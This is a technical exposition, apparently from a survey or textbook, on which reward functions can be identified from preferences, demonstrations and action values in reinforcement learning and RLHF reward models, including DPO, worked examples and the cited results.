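Suppose people prefer the first option 73% of the time, which means log-odds of 1. The first option could be better by 1, with attention 1 and no default, or worse by 5, with attention 1 and a default of 6 in its favour. If both attention and defaults can vary freely from pair to pair, every reward fits the data perfectly. If there are no defaults but attention still varies, any reward that puts the options in the right order fits, so noisy comparisons reveal no more than noiseless ones. A learner can therefore recover the size of a difference in reward only by assuming that the noise is comparable across questions. The same problem affects comparisons of language model answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that a model that learns the noise of each answer along with its reward cannot determine the scale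 of the reward.

A wrong model of how people form preferences is not always harmful. People may judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, rather than by the sum of its rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites a 2024 result that a learner who wrongly assumes people add up rewards will learn the optimal advantage function, which is the value of each action minus the value of the best action in the same state. Shaping the true reward with the optimal value of each state as the potential, and then averaging over next states, gives the same function. Both steps preserve the policy ordering, so the learner still ranks all policies correctly in the same environment.

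### Ordering and combining the sources

The table below gives the results for an environment where the agent can reach every state. In every row, the rewards of impossible transitions can also take any value. The last two columns assume the reward is used in the environment that produced the data.

| Data | Reward fixed up to | Enough to rank all policies? | Enough for an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
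| Noisy comparisons of fragments | no other change | yes | yes |
| Exact returns of full trajectories | shaping with potential 0 in starting states | yes | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | shaping with equal potentials in starting states | yes | yes |
| Choices between lotteries | the same shaping, and scaling | yes | yes |
| Action values | redistribution | yes | yes |
| Soft-optimal policy | shaping and redistribution | yes | yes |
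| Optimal policy | optimality-preserving transformations | rarely | yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | depends on the environment | not always | not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | at least scaling and shaping with equal potentials in starting states | not always | not always |

Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments refine every other source in the table, meaning that they distinguish any two rewards that another source can distinguish. Exact returns refine noisy comparisons of full trajectories, which refine choices between lotteries. Action values refine soft-optimal policies, which refine optimal policies.

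A "no" in the table does not indicate how much loss the ambiguity can cause. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure this loss for a given application. They propose choosing whatever performs best under the least favourable reward that fits the data.

Two data sources may each rule out rewards that the other allows, so that neither refines the other. Exact returns and action values are one such pair. Redistribution changes exact returns but not action values, while shaping with potential 0 in the starting states usually changes action values but not exact returns. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves a smaller class of rewards than either leaves alone, because a reward must then be consistent with both.

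Exact returns and action values together determine the reward of every possible transition. Suppose a change to the reward affects neither. Because the returns stay the same, the change must be shaping with some potential Φ. Because the action values stay the same, the added terms must average 0 for every state and action, so Φ(s) = γE[Φ(S′)]. The largest absolute value of Φ is then at most γ times itself, which is possible only if Φ is 0 everywhere.

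Combining data sources is usually less productive, because most sources from a single environment leave similar ambiguities about the reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

### Demonstrations from several environments

An expert who acts with two different discount factors can reveal what one discount factor hides. In the A/B environment, let the reward be a for staying, b for going and c for each step in B, and let p be the probability that a soft-optimal expert with β = 1 goes. Applying the formula of Cao and colleagues to all three transitions and eliminating v gives

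(1 − γ)(b − a) + γ(c − a) = (1 − γ) log p − log(1 − p).

The demonstrations thus reveal a weighted average of b − a and c − a, with weights that depend on the discount factor. These differences are −1 and 2 under R1, and 2 and −1 under R2. With γ = 0.5, the average is 0.5 under both rewards, and the expert goes with probability 0.55. With γ = 0.2, the average is −0.4 under R1 and 1.4 under R2, and the expert goes with probability 0.35 and 0.79 respectively. Demonstrations at two discount factors give two equations, which determine both differences and leave only an added constant unknown.

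Cao and colleagues prove that soft-optimal demonstrations under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine a reward that depends on states and actions, up to a constant. The learner has to know both discount factors, and the reward must be the same in both cases.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments. Their agent is optimal rather than soft-optimal, and its reward depends only on the state. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Rewards are equivalent in this sense exactly when they differ only by positive scaling and an added constant, as (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) do. Amin and Singh prove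 that a learner who can choose any transition probabilities can remove all other ambiguity with a logarithmic number of environments.

A simplified case shows how so few environments can be enough. Suppose the learner knows which states are best and worst, and sets their rewards to 1 and 0. In any other state, it offers the agent a choice between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability q and to the worst otherwise. The agent gambles if q is higher than the reward of its current state, so each choice lets the learner halve the range of possible rewards for that state. An environment can offer this choice in many states at once, so ten environments can narrow the range for each of those states to about a thousandth of its original size.

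As an exception, Amin and Singh do not require a learner to recognise an agent whose reward is constant, because a constant reward fits every possible set of observations.

Experimenters can rarely build any environment they like. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the reward cannot be identified from any number of experts if the environment contains exogenous variables, which the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. If part of the reward depends only on the weather, every policy collects the same amount of that part, so behaviour cannot reveal how large it is. The paper also finds that the recovered reward may still be good enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment.

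The choice of environments can matter more than the amount of data from each. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same reward features but different layouts. Unlimited feedback from the first layout rules out every reward that unlimited feedback from the second rules out, and some others. A learner taught in the first therefore recovers a reward that works in both, but one taught only in the second may fail in the first.

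### Continuous states and finite data

A robot's joint angles and motor forces vary continuously, so theorems for finite state and action spaces do not cover them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result for soft-optimal experts to Borel state and action spaces, a broad class that includes continuous ones. Tasks last a fixed number of steps, and rewards may depend on the time step, the state and the action. In this setting, two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, with a potential that may change over time, and by changes on events of probability zero.

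The second kind of change extends the freedom that finite environments allow for unreachable transitions. In a continuous space, even a reachable state can have probability zero. A robot arm whose angle varies continuously may have no chance of stopping at exactly 30 degrees, so a reward of a million for that angle would not affect the demonstrations. The reward does not determine which events have probability zero, because every soft-optimal policy spreads its choices over all available actions. If the learner knew the expert's action probabilities in every state, including states that never occur, shaping would be the only change it could not detect.

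Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also drop the assumption of infinite data, for rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. If the data can identify all the weights, the squared error of the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. The gap between the learned behaviour and the best imitation that the features allow shrinks at the same rate. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning gave only 1/√n for a comparable gap, so halving the gap could take four times as many demonstrations rather than twice as many. In deterministic environments, if some choice of weights explains the expert exactly, no method can improve on the new rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

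Some combinations of weights may be unidentifiable because changing them only shapes the reward, apart from events of probability zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that these combinations do not depend on the true weights. They are the directions in which the learner's loss function is completely flat, so a researcher can find them by computing its curvature at any single choice of weights.

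## Reward models for language models

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model to give answers that people like. They start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect pairs of its answers to the same prompt, and ask people which answer in each pair is better. They use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score r(x, y). They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Each episode lasts one step, with the prompt as the state, the whole answer as the action, and the score as the reward.

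### Training on pairs of answers

The standard choice model is the one that Christiano and colleagues applied to video clips, known as the Bradley–Terry model after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. With the scores of answers in place of the summed rewards of clips, the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the network to make the average of −log σ(preferred score − other score) as small as possible. A pair adds 0.31 to this loss if the preferred answer leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences between rewards.

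According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the answer with the higher total, and that the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. A Gaussian distribution would be just as natural, but the same choices would then imply different scores. For example, the gap in scores implied by a 95% preference is about three times the gap implied by a 73% preference under the logistic distribution, but about 2.7 times under the Gaussian.

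Sun and colleagues also point out that the data are sparse. A public leaderboard that ranks 130 chatbots with the same formula had 1.7 million comparisons, whereas a reward model's training set usually compares each answer only once. If every answer had its own independent score, such data would determine only the difference between the two scores in each pair. A reward model can learn more than this because it computes scores from features of the text, so what it learns from one pair affects its scores for others.

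### Adding a constant to each prompt

Let c(x) be any amount that depends on the prompt but not on the answer, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

so r and r′ predict the same preferences and have the same loss on any set of pairs.

Suppose the two answers to one prompt have scores of 2 and 1, and the two answers to another have scores of 0 and −3. The model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability σ(1) = 0.73 for the first prompt and σ(3) = 0.95 for the second. Adding 10 to the second prompt's scores makes them 10 and 7, but the probabilities are still 0.73 and 0.95.

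Adding a separate constant to the reward for each prompt is a form of potential shaping in which each prompt is a starting state. Noisy comparisons of full trajectories allow only shaping with the same potential in every starting state, because people can compare trajectories that start in different states. Annotators of language models normally compare answers to a single prompt, so each prompt's constant remains free. Comparing answers to different prompts would require those prompts to share a constant. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing answers only within a prompt, though it may be hard to decide whether a good poem is better than a good proof.

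### Why the trained policy stays the same

A reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. Developers therefore penalise the language model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one they started from. For each prompt, the policy π has to maximise the average, over its own answers, of

r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π_ref is the reference model and the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Most papers call it β.) The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of π from π_ref. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

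To find the best policy, multiply the reference probability of each answer by exp(r(x, y)/λ) and divide by the sum of these products, Z(x), to make the probabilities add up to 1:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r(x, y) turns the objective into λ log Z(x) minus λ times the KL divergence of π from π\*. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so π = π\* maximises the objective.

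Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies every product, and therefore Z(x), by exp(c(x)/λ). The factor cancels, so π\* stays the same. For example, let λ be 1 and suppose the reference model gives the answer with score 2 a probability of 0.2 and the answer with score 1 a probability of 0.8. The products are 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and 0.8 × e = 2.17, so the best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. Adding 10 to both scores makes each product about 22,000 times as large but does not change these probabilities.

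### One policy for each class of rewards

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy under the penalty. Conversely, for a given λ and reference model, two rewards with the same π\* are equivalent, because by the expression for r(x, y) above they can differ only in the term λ log Z(x), which depends on the prompt alone.

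Every equivalence class therefore corresponds to one policy. Dropping λ log Z(x) from a reward leaves

λ log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

which belongs to the same class. In the example, log Z is 1.30, so the scores 2 and 1 become 0.70 and −0.30, and so do 12 and 11. No other member of the class has this form. If two members did, their policies would differ by a factor that is the same for every answer to a prompt, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, that factor must be 1. The result requires λ to be positive and the reference model to give every answer a nonzero probability. If the reference never produces some answer, neither does the optimal policy, whatever its score.

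Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this correspondence to skip the reward model. It uses λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the score in the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the pairs. This score omits the term λ log Z(x), which would take a lot of computation but cancels in every comparison. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's summaries beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained by standard RLHF.

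### When the optimal policy favours the worse answer

In the example above, people prefer the first answer 73% of the time, but the optimal policy produces the second answer more often. The reference model favours the second answer so strongly that a difference of 1 in the scores doesn't make up for it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO implicitly assumes that this never happens, meaning that the optimal policy always gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the other one. For a preferred answer y₁ and another answer y₂, this assumption holds exactly when

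log(π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) > −(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / λ.

In the example, the left side is −1.39 and the right side is −1. Yang and colleagues found that the assumption failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a common preference dataset when the reference model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and λ was 0.1.

Yang and colleagues' theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the assumption holds for every pair. The "only if" part is too strong. They concede in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO is valid even when the assumption fails, and that RLHF then also produces a policy that favours the worse answer. To show that the two objectives differ, their proof counts each pair as labelled in one direction only. DPO can then always lower its loss by making the preferred answer more likely, so π\* does not minimise the loss. But this is also true of pairs that satisfy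 the assumption. A reward model with a free score for each answer would have the same problem, because its best fit to such labels is an infinite difference between the two scores.

The outcome is different if labels occur in the proportions that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) assumes. If 73% of annotators choose the first answer in the example, the DPO loss is lowest when the implied scores differ by 1. The probabilities are then 0.40 and 0.60, the same as RLHF gives.

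Without the assumption, the trained model is no longer guaranteed to favour the answers people prefer. In practice, training may stall while the worse answer is still the more likely one, because DPO's corrections to a pair weaken as the model improves on the reference. Yang and colleagues made reference models deliberately bad by training them on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. After DPO training, the models had length-adjusted win rates of 15% to 17% on a benchmark of conversational answers. Adding a margin to the loss, which pushes the model harder towards the preferred answer, raised these to between 24% and 28%.

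Gopalan and colleagues point out that, for DPO to match RLHF, the language model must also be able to represent the policy that corresponds to the true reward. Real networks have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so they can represent only some policies. In a small example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It can therefore make the second answer, which is the best, more likely than the third only by making the first less likely than the third.

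Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, whose rewards differ by 1. DPO fits this difference by setting θ to about 1/λ. With λ = 2, the probabilities become 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The best answer becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. RLHF would move θ in the other direction, since that raises the average reward. Infinite data from perfectly consistent Bradley–Terry annotators would not help, because the model cannot represent any reward in the right class. Which wrong class DPO selects depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

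### Scores across prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, to decide which prompts to send to a stronger model, and to block bad answers. These uses compare scores across prompts, but the pairwise loss does not determine how scores for different prompts relate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single Bradley–Terry score is not the probability that an answer is correct, and that routing and safety checks need a separate calibration step.

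Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores doesn't affect predicted preferences or training with the KL penalty, but it can completely change which data a common threshold selects. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 2 and 1, two answers to another score 0 and −3, and the threshold is set to keep the best two of the four. A threshold of 0.5 keeps both answers to the first prompt. If 10 is added to the second prompt's scores, they become 10 and 7, and the threshold must lie between 2 and 7, which keeps both answers to the second prompt instead.

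Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much this matters for real reward models. Their protocol pools the answers to many prompts, keeps the highest-scoring 30%, and checks the quality of those answers against labels that the reward model did not produce. The main test used 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The researchers then subtracted from each answer's score the reward model's average score for twelve other answers to the same prompt, which leaves the order of the answers to each prompt unchanged.

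All six reward models in the main analysis selected worse answers after the shift. Before the shift, the selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. The shift replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers and lowered the average by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It moved the selection away from prompts where most answers were good and towards prompts where most were poor. The average also fell, by 0.10 and 0.22 points, for two Claude models that scored the answers directly.

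Three of the six reward models had learned from pairwise preferences, and these lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points. Their training loss did not determine the constant for each prompt, yet the constants in the trained networks contained useful information about quality. Presumably the features that distinguish good answers from bad ones within a prompt also do so across prompts. The loss does not guarantee this, and another network with the same loss could have less useful constants.

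A regression loss, which compares each score with a numerical rating, does constrain them. For one prompt, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average squared error = variance of the errors + (average score − average rating)².

Adding the same amount to every score changes the other term but not the variance. If the second prompt's scores exactly match its ratings of 0 and −3, adding 10 to both scores raises the average squared error from 0 to 100 but leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged.

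Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test whether the average ratings make the difference. They trained three versions of the same network, one with the full regression loss, one with the average ratings shuffled among prompts, and one without the term for averages. They ran each version with five random seeds and tested it on 1,123 new prompts. With 1.7 billion parameters, the full version selected answers rated 0.11 points higher than the shuffled version and 0.12 points higher than the version without averages. But the version without averages ranked answers to the same prompt best, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3% for the full version. Tests that only compare answers to one prompt would therefore favour the model that is worse at selecting data. It is not yet clear how much the better selection helps later training, since a preliminary comparison of models fine-tuned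 on the filtered data found no difference.

### Doubling the scores and measuring strength

Doubling all scores keeps their order, so it doesn't change which answer to a prompt is best or which 30% of a pool scores highest. But the predicted preferences change. In the example, the score differences grow from 1 and 3 to 2 and 6, which raises the probabilities from 0.73 and 0.95 to 0.88 and 0.998.

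Doubling the scores also changes the best policy. Positive scaling preserves the ordering of policies when only the reward counts, but here the KL penalty does not double with the reward. The formula for π\* depends on r and λ only through the ratio r/λ, so doubling the scores has the same effect as halving λ, and doubling both leaves the policy unchanged. Raising the scores from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 while λ stays fixed changes the answers' probabilities under the best policy from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.65 and 0.35, which makes the preferred answer the more likely one.

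| Change to the scores | Predicted preferences | Best answer to each prompt | Optimal policy with the penalty | Top 30% across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same number to all | same | same | same | same |
| Add a different number for each prompt | same | same | same | may change |
| Double all | change | same | changes unless λ also doubles | same |
| Cube all | usually change | same | usually changes | same |

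Two reward models can therefore agree on predicted preferences but not on selection across prompts, and vice versa. Choosing the best answer to each prompt requires less than either kind of agreement. Sun and colleagues argue that for this purpose a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, and they propose training ordinary classifiers instead of Bradley–Terry models.

The size of reward differences still matters when outcomes are uncertain, but a single choice between two answers shows only which one the annotator prefers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) adds information about preference strength by ranking the comparisons themselves. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, so the method can sort one annotator's comparisons by response time and train the reward model to give larger differences to the faster choices. In tests with simulated response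 times, it matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data.

Suppose three answers to a prompt have scores of either 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3. Both sets of scores put the answers in the same order, but the preference for the third answer over the second is stronger than the preference for the second over the first under 0, 1 and 3, and weaker under 0, 2 and 3. Ranking the preferences by strength therefore distinguishes the two sets. With only three answers, such a ranking could not distinguish 0, 1 and 3 from 0, 1 and 4, but more answers with intermediate scores narrow the possibilities. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a result that, under reasonable assumptions, these rankings identify the reward up to a linear transformation, meaning positive scaling and an added constant. If each comparison involves only one prompt, the constant can still differ between prompts, because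 the strength of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt.

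## Changing the environment or the inputs a reward can read

For an agent that acts over many steps, whether two rewards are equivalent depends on the discount factor and the transition probabilities. A language model trained on single answers has no later rewards to discount.

### A different discount factor

R1 and the lump-sum reward R2 are equivalent at a discount factor of 0.5 but not at 0.9. At 0.9, staying forever returns 10 under both rewards. Going to B at once returns 27 under R1 but 3 under R2, so it is better than staying only under R1.

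R2 comes from R1 by potential shaping, and shaping works only for the discount factor in its formula. Suppose somebody shapes a reward with discount factor γ₁ and an agent then uses γ₂. The added term splits into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is shaping for the new discount factor, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. The rest is a real reward for entering s′, proportional to the potential of s′. B has potential 6, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the agent loses 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 on every step that ends in B. The discounted losses add up to 24, which is the difference between 27 and 3.

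Going is better than staying under R1 if the discount factor is above 1/3, and under R2 if it is below 2/3, so the two rewards order the policies the same way between these values. For other members of the class, a much smaller change in the discount factor can reverse the ordering. If B has potential 600, the reward for going is 300 and the reward for each step in B is −297. Going returns 3 at a discount factor of 0.5, but at 0.51 it returns about −9, while staying returns about 2. Under R1, going returns 3.1 at 0.51 and is still better.

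Skalse and Abate prove that if a data source cannot detect shaping, then for any other discount factor some of the rewards that fit the data have the wrong optimal policies. Some even rank policies in almost the opposite order. This holds in nearly every environment, since it requires only that in at least one state, the choice of action affects the probabilities of the next state. Without this, an agent never has to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later.

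### Different transition probabilities

Suppose now that when the agent tries to go from A to B, it succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips and stays in A. Under both reward functions, choosing to stay in A gives 2 per step and steps in B give 0. The discount factor is 0.5. The first reward function gives 5 for a successful attempt and 0 for a slip, while the second gives 0 for a success and 20 for a slip. The average reward for an attempt is 0.8 × 5 = 4 under the first and 0.2 × 20 = 4 under the second, so they differ only by successor redistribution, and every policy has the same expected return under both.

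If the floor gets more slippery and attempts succeed only half the time, the averages become 2.5 and 10. An agent that keeps trying until it reaches B has an expected return of

average reward per attempt / (1 − 0.5 × probability of slipping).

| Probability of success | Keep trying, 5 for success | Keep trying, 20 for a slip | Stay forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.44 | 4.44 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 13.33 | 4 |

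An expert on the original floor would behave the same way under both rewards, but on the new floor the first reward favours staying and the second favours trying.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a learned reward can go wrong by any amount when the transition probabilities change. For any true reward, any two sets of transition probabilities, and any table of numbers L(s, a), some redistribution of the true reward under the first set has an expected reward of exactly L(s, a) under the second, for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two.

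The proof handles each state and action separately. Let p and q be the old and new lists of next-state probabilities, and let x be the list of rewards to choose, one for each next state. These rewards must satisfy two equations:

- the average of x under p equals the true expected reward
- the average of x under q equals L(s, a)

Two different probability lists cannot be multiples of each other, because each adds up to 1, so the two equations are linearly independent and always have a solution.

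For example, an attempt is worth 4 on the original floor and −100 on the more slippery one if 0.8x + 0.2y = 4 and 0.5x + 0.5y = −100, where x is the reward for success and y the reward for a slip. This gives x = 73.3 and y = −273.3. If the probability of success falls only from 0.8 to 0.79, the same two values require x = 2,084 and y = −8,316. A smaller change in the environment can therefore lower the value of an attempt by just as much, but only with rewards of larger magnitude.

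The theorem applies to every data source that redistribution leaves unchanged. These include action values and anything computable from them, such as optimal and soft-optimal policies. The theorem matters because people often learn a reward in a simulator and use it on a real robot.

Other data sources give better results. In the table below, every state is reachable in the original environment, and the new environment allows only transitions that were already possible.

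| Data | Changes the data do not reveal | Ranks policies correctly with new transition probabilities? | Ranks policies correctly with a new discount factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | none | yes | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | shaping with equal potentials in starting states | yes | usually not |
| Action values | redistribution | not always | yes |
| Soft-optimal policy | shaping and redistribution | not always | not always |

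A new starting distribution causes no trouble in any row.

Two rewards can rank policies alike under all transition probabilities even if they differ by more than shaping and scaling. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example. One reward is 1 if a certain action leaves the agent where it is and 0.5 if the action moves it to a second state. The other reward swaps these two values, and both rewards are 0 for everything else. Under either reward, a policy's expected return is the discounted number of times it takes that action, multiplied by a positive number that does not depend on the policy. New transition probabilities may change this number but not the order of the policies.

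### Learners that assume the wrong environment

A learner can also be wrong about the environment in which the expert acted. Suppose the true reward is R1 and the expert is soft-optimal with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.2, so it goes to B with probability 0.35. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.5 would infer from this probability that staying is better at 0.5, although going is better at 0.5 under R1.

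*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under the standard models of experts, a learner that assumes the wrong transition probabilities, or the wrong discount factor in an environment where actions matter, cannot be guaranteed to learn a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. This holds whether the reward is used in the environment the learner assumed, the expert's environment or a third one. By contrast, getting β wrong for a soft-optimal expert only rescales the learned reward.

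The 2023 conference version of that work supposed that a small mistake would lead to similar policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that this is not guaranteed. They used a distance between rewards that is 0 for identical policy orderings, 1 for opposite orderings and about 0.5 for unrelated rewards. However small the mistake in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. They point out that estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a learner is unlikely to get the discount factor exactly right.

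These worst-case results require enormous rewards. If every learned reward lies between −M and M, changing the outcome probabilities from p to q can shift an action's expected reward by at most M times the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. When the probability of success falls from 0.8 to 0.79, that sum is 0.02, so with rewards between −20 and 20 the expected reward shifts by at most 0.4. A small mistake in the probabilities is therefore much less dangerous for a learner that has good reason to rule out huge rewards.

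Demonstrations from several environments can also help identify the reward. Suppose an attempt succeeds 80% of the time on one floor and 50% on another, and otherwise ends in a slip. If the average reward is 4 on the first floor and 2.5 on the second, then success must be worth 5 and a slip 0. An action with more possible outcomes needs more environments, one for each outcome if nothing else constrains the rewards.

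*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose among the available sets of transition probabilities, so that it needs fewer demonstrations. The method first cycles through all the sets to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks the ones that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. The paper proves a bound on the number of demonstrations needed to learn a reward that transfers to any transition probabilities. The rate in this bound does not depend on how many sets are available.

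### Rewards that read only the state and action

Many papers define rewards on states and actions alone. This language excludes both rewards in the slipping example, because each assigns different values to success and failure. Replacing each reward with its average gives the same function, which assigns 4 to every attempt. Redistribution can't change a reward in this language, so action values determine the reward completely.

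Shaping mostly survives. The usual term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state, but its average does not. Two state-action rewards R and R′ therefore have the same policy ordering exactly when

R′(s, a) = c·R(s, a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s)

for some positive c and some potential Φ. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that it is easy to miss these changes by restricting shaping and redistribution separately. Shaping alone may produce a reward outside the language, and redistribution can then bring it back in.

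An appendix by Skalse and colleagues seems to make this mistake when it concludes that, for state-action rewards, a soft-optimal policy leaves the same ambiguity about the reward as noisy comparisons of trajectories. On the first slippery floor, a potential of 6 for B adds 2.4 to the reward for each attempt and subtracts 3 from the reward for each step in B. This changes neither the soft-optimal policy nor any policy's expected return from A. But a trajectory's return falls by 0.6 if it succeeds at the first attempt and rises by 2.1 if it slips once and then succeeds, so comparisons of trajectories would reveal the change. The conclusion does hold in deterministic environments with one starting state.

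The narrower language makes transfer easier but doesn't guarantee it. When the transition probabilities change, shaping that was harmless before leaves an error of

γ(E_old[Φ(S′)] − E_new[Φ(S′)])

in the reward for each state and action. Suppose the true reward is 2 for staying, 4 for an attempt and 0 in B. Giving B a potential of −20 produces a reward of 2 for staying, −4 for an attempt and 10 for each step in B. If attempts succeed with probability 0.8, persistent trying returns 4.44 under both rewards. If they succeed with probability 0.5, it returns 5.33 under the true reward and 1.33 under the shaped one, while staying returns 4. The errors can still be large, but there is now only one free number per state, so they can no longer take any value independently for each action.

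### Rewards that read only the state

If rewards depend only on the current state, a shaping term must have the same average for every action in a state. Two state rewards r and r′ therefore have the same policy ordering exactly when

r′(s) = c·r(s) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s)

for some positive c and some potential Φ whose expected value at the next step does not depend on the agent's action.

In the original A/B environment, the agent can choose between A and B as its next state, so A and B must have the same potential. Shaping can then only add a constant. The discount factor also no longer affects the policy ordering, since going is better than staying whenever B gives more reward than A.

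This simplicity depends on the layout of the environment. If the agent must pass through a new state C to get from A to B, then A and C must have the same potential, because the agent chooses between them. B's potential can take any value, because the agent never chooses between B and another state. With a discount factor of 0.5, rewards of 1 in A, 0 in C and 3 in B are then equivalent to rewards of 1 in A, 3 in C and 0 in B. Leaving A at once returns 2.5 under both, and staying returns 2. The first reward is again spread over the time spent in B and the second is again a lump sum, received in C, so their equivalence again depends on the discount factor. At 0.9, staying returns 10, while leaving returns 25.3 under the first reward and 3.7 under the second, so only the first favors leaving.

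A potential that depends only on things the agent cannot influence, such as the weather, also meets the condition, so that source of ambiguity remains too.

### Random rewards and features

In some tasks, the reward for the same transition is random. A learner then has to find a probability distribution for each transition rather than a single number, which adds a further ambiguity. A certain reward of 5 and a coin toss between 0 and 10 have the same average, so anything that depends only on expected rewards is the same under both. Skalse and colleagues note that this ambiguity is harmless in most applications, which use only the averages, but that it matters for a risk-averse agent, which would prefer the certain 5.

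Another common language for specifying rewards is a weighted sum of features. Changing the weights preserves the ordering of policies only if the change amounts to some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution, and which of these changes are possible depends on the features. In the A/B environment, suppose one feature marks staying in A and the other marks every step that ends in B. The step from A to B and each step within B then have the same reward, so changing the weights cannot move reward from one to the other. Using separate features for the two kinds of step makes this possible again.

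The table lists the changes that preserve the policy ordering in a known environment where every state is reachable.

| What the reward may depend on | Changes that preserve the policy ordering |
|---|---|
| state, action and next state | scaling, shaping and redistribution |
| state and action | scaling, and adding the average shaping term |
| state | scaling, and adding the average shaping term if it is the same for all actions |
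| state, action, next state and chance | those in the first row, and changes to the distributions that keep their averages |
| weighted features of a transition | those in the first row that the weights can express |

An even narrower language allows only one transition to have a nonzero reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* remarks that the discount factor then has no effect on which policies are optimal, so using the wrong value does a learner no harm. This is true in deterministic environments, where the agent should reach a positive reward as soon as possible, but it can be false in stochastic ones. If a risky route reaches the reward with probability 1/2 and a sure route takes one step longer, the risky route is better when the discount factor is below 0.5 and worse when it is above 0.5.

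### When a narrower language is a mistake

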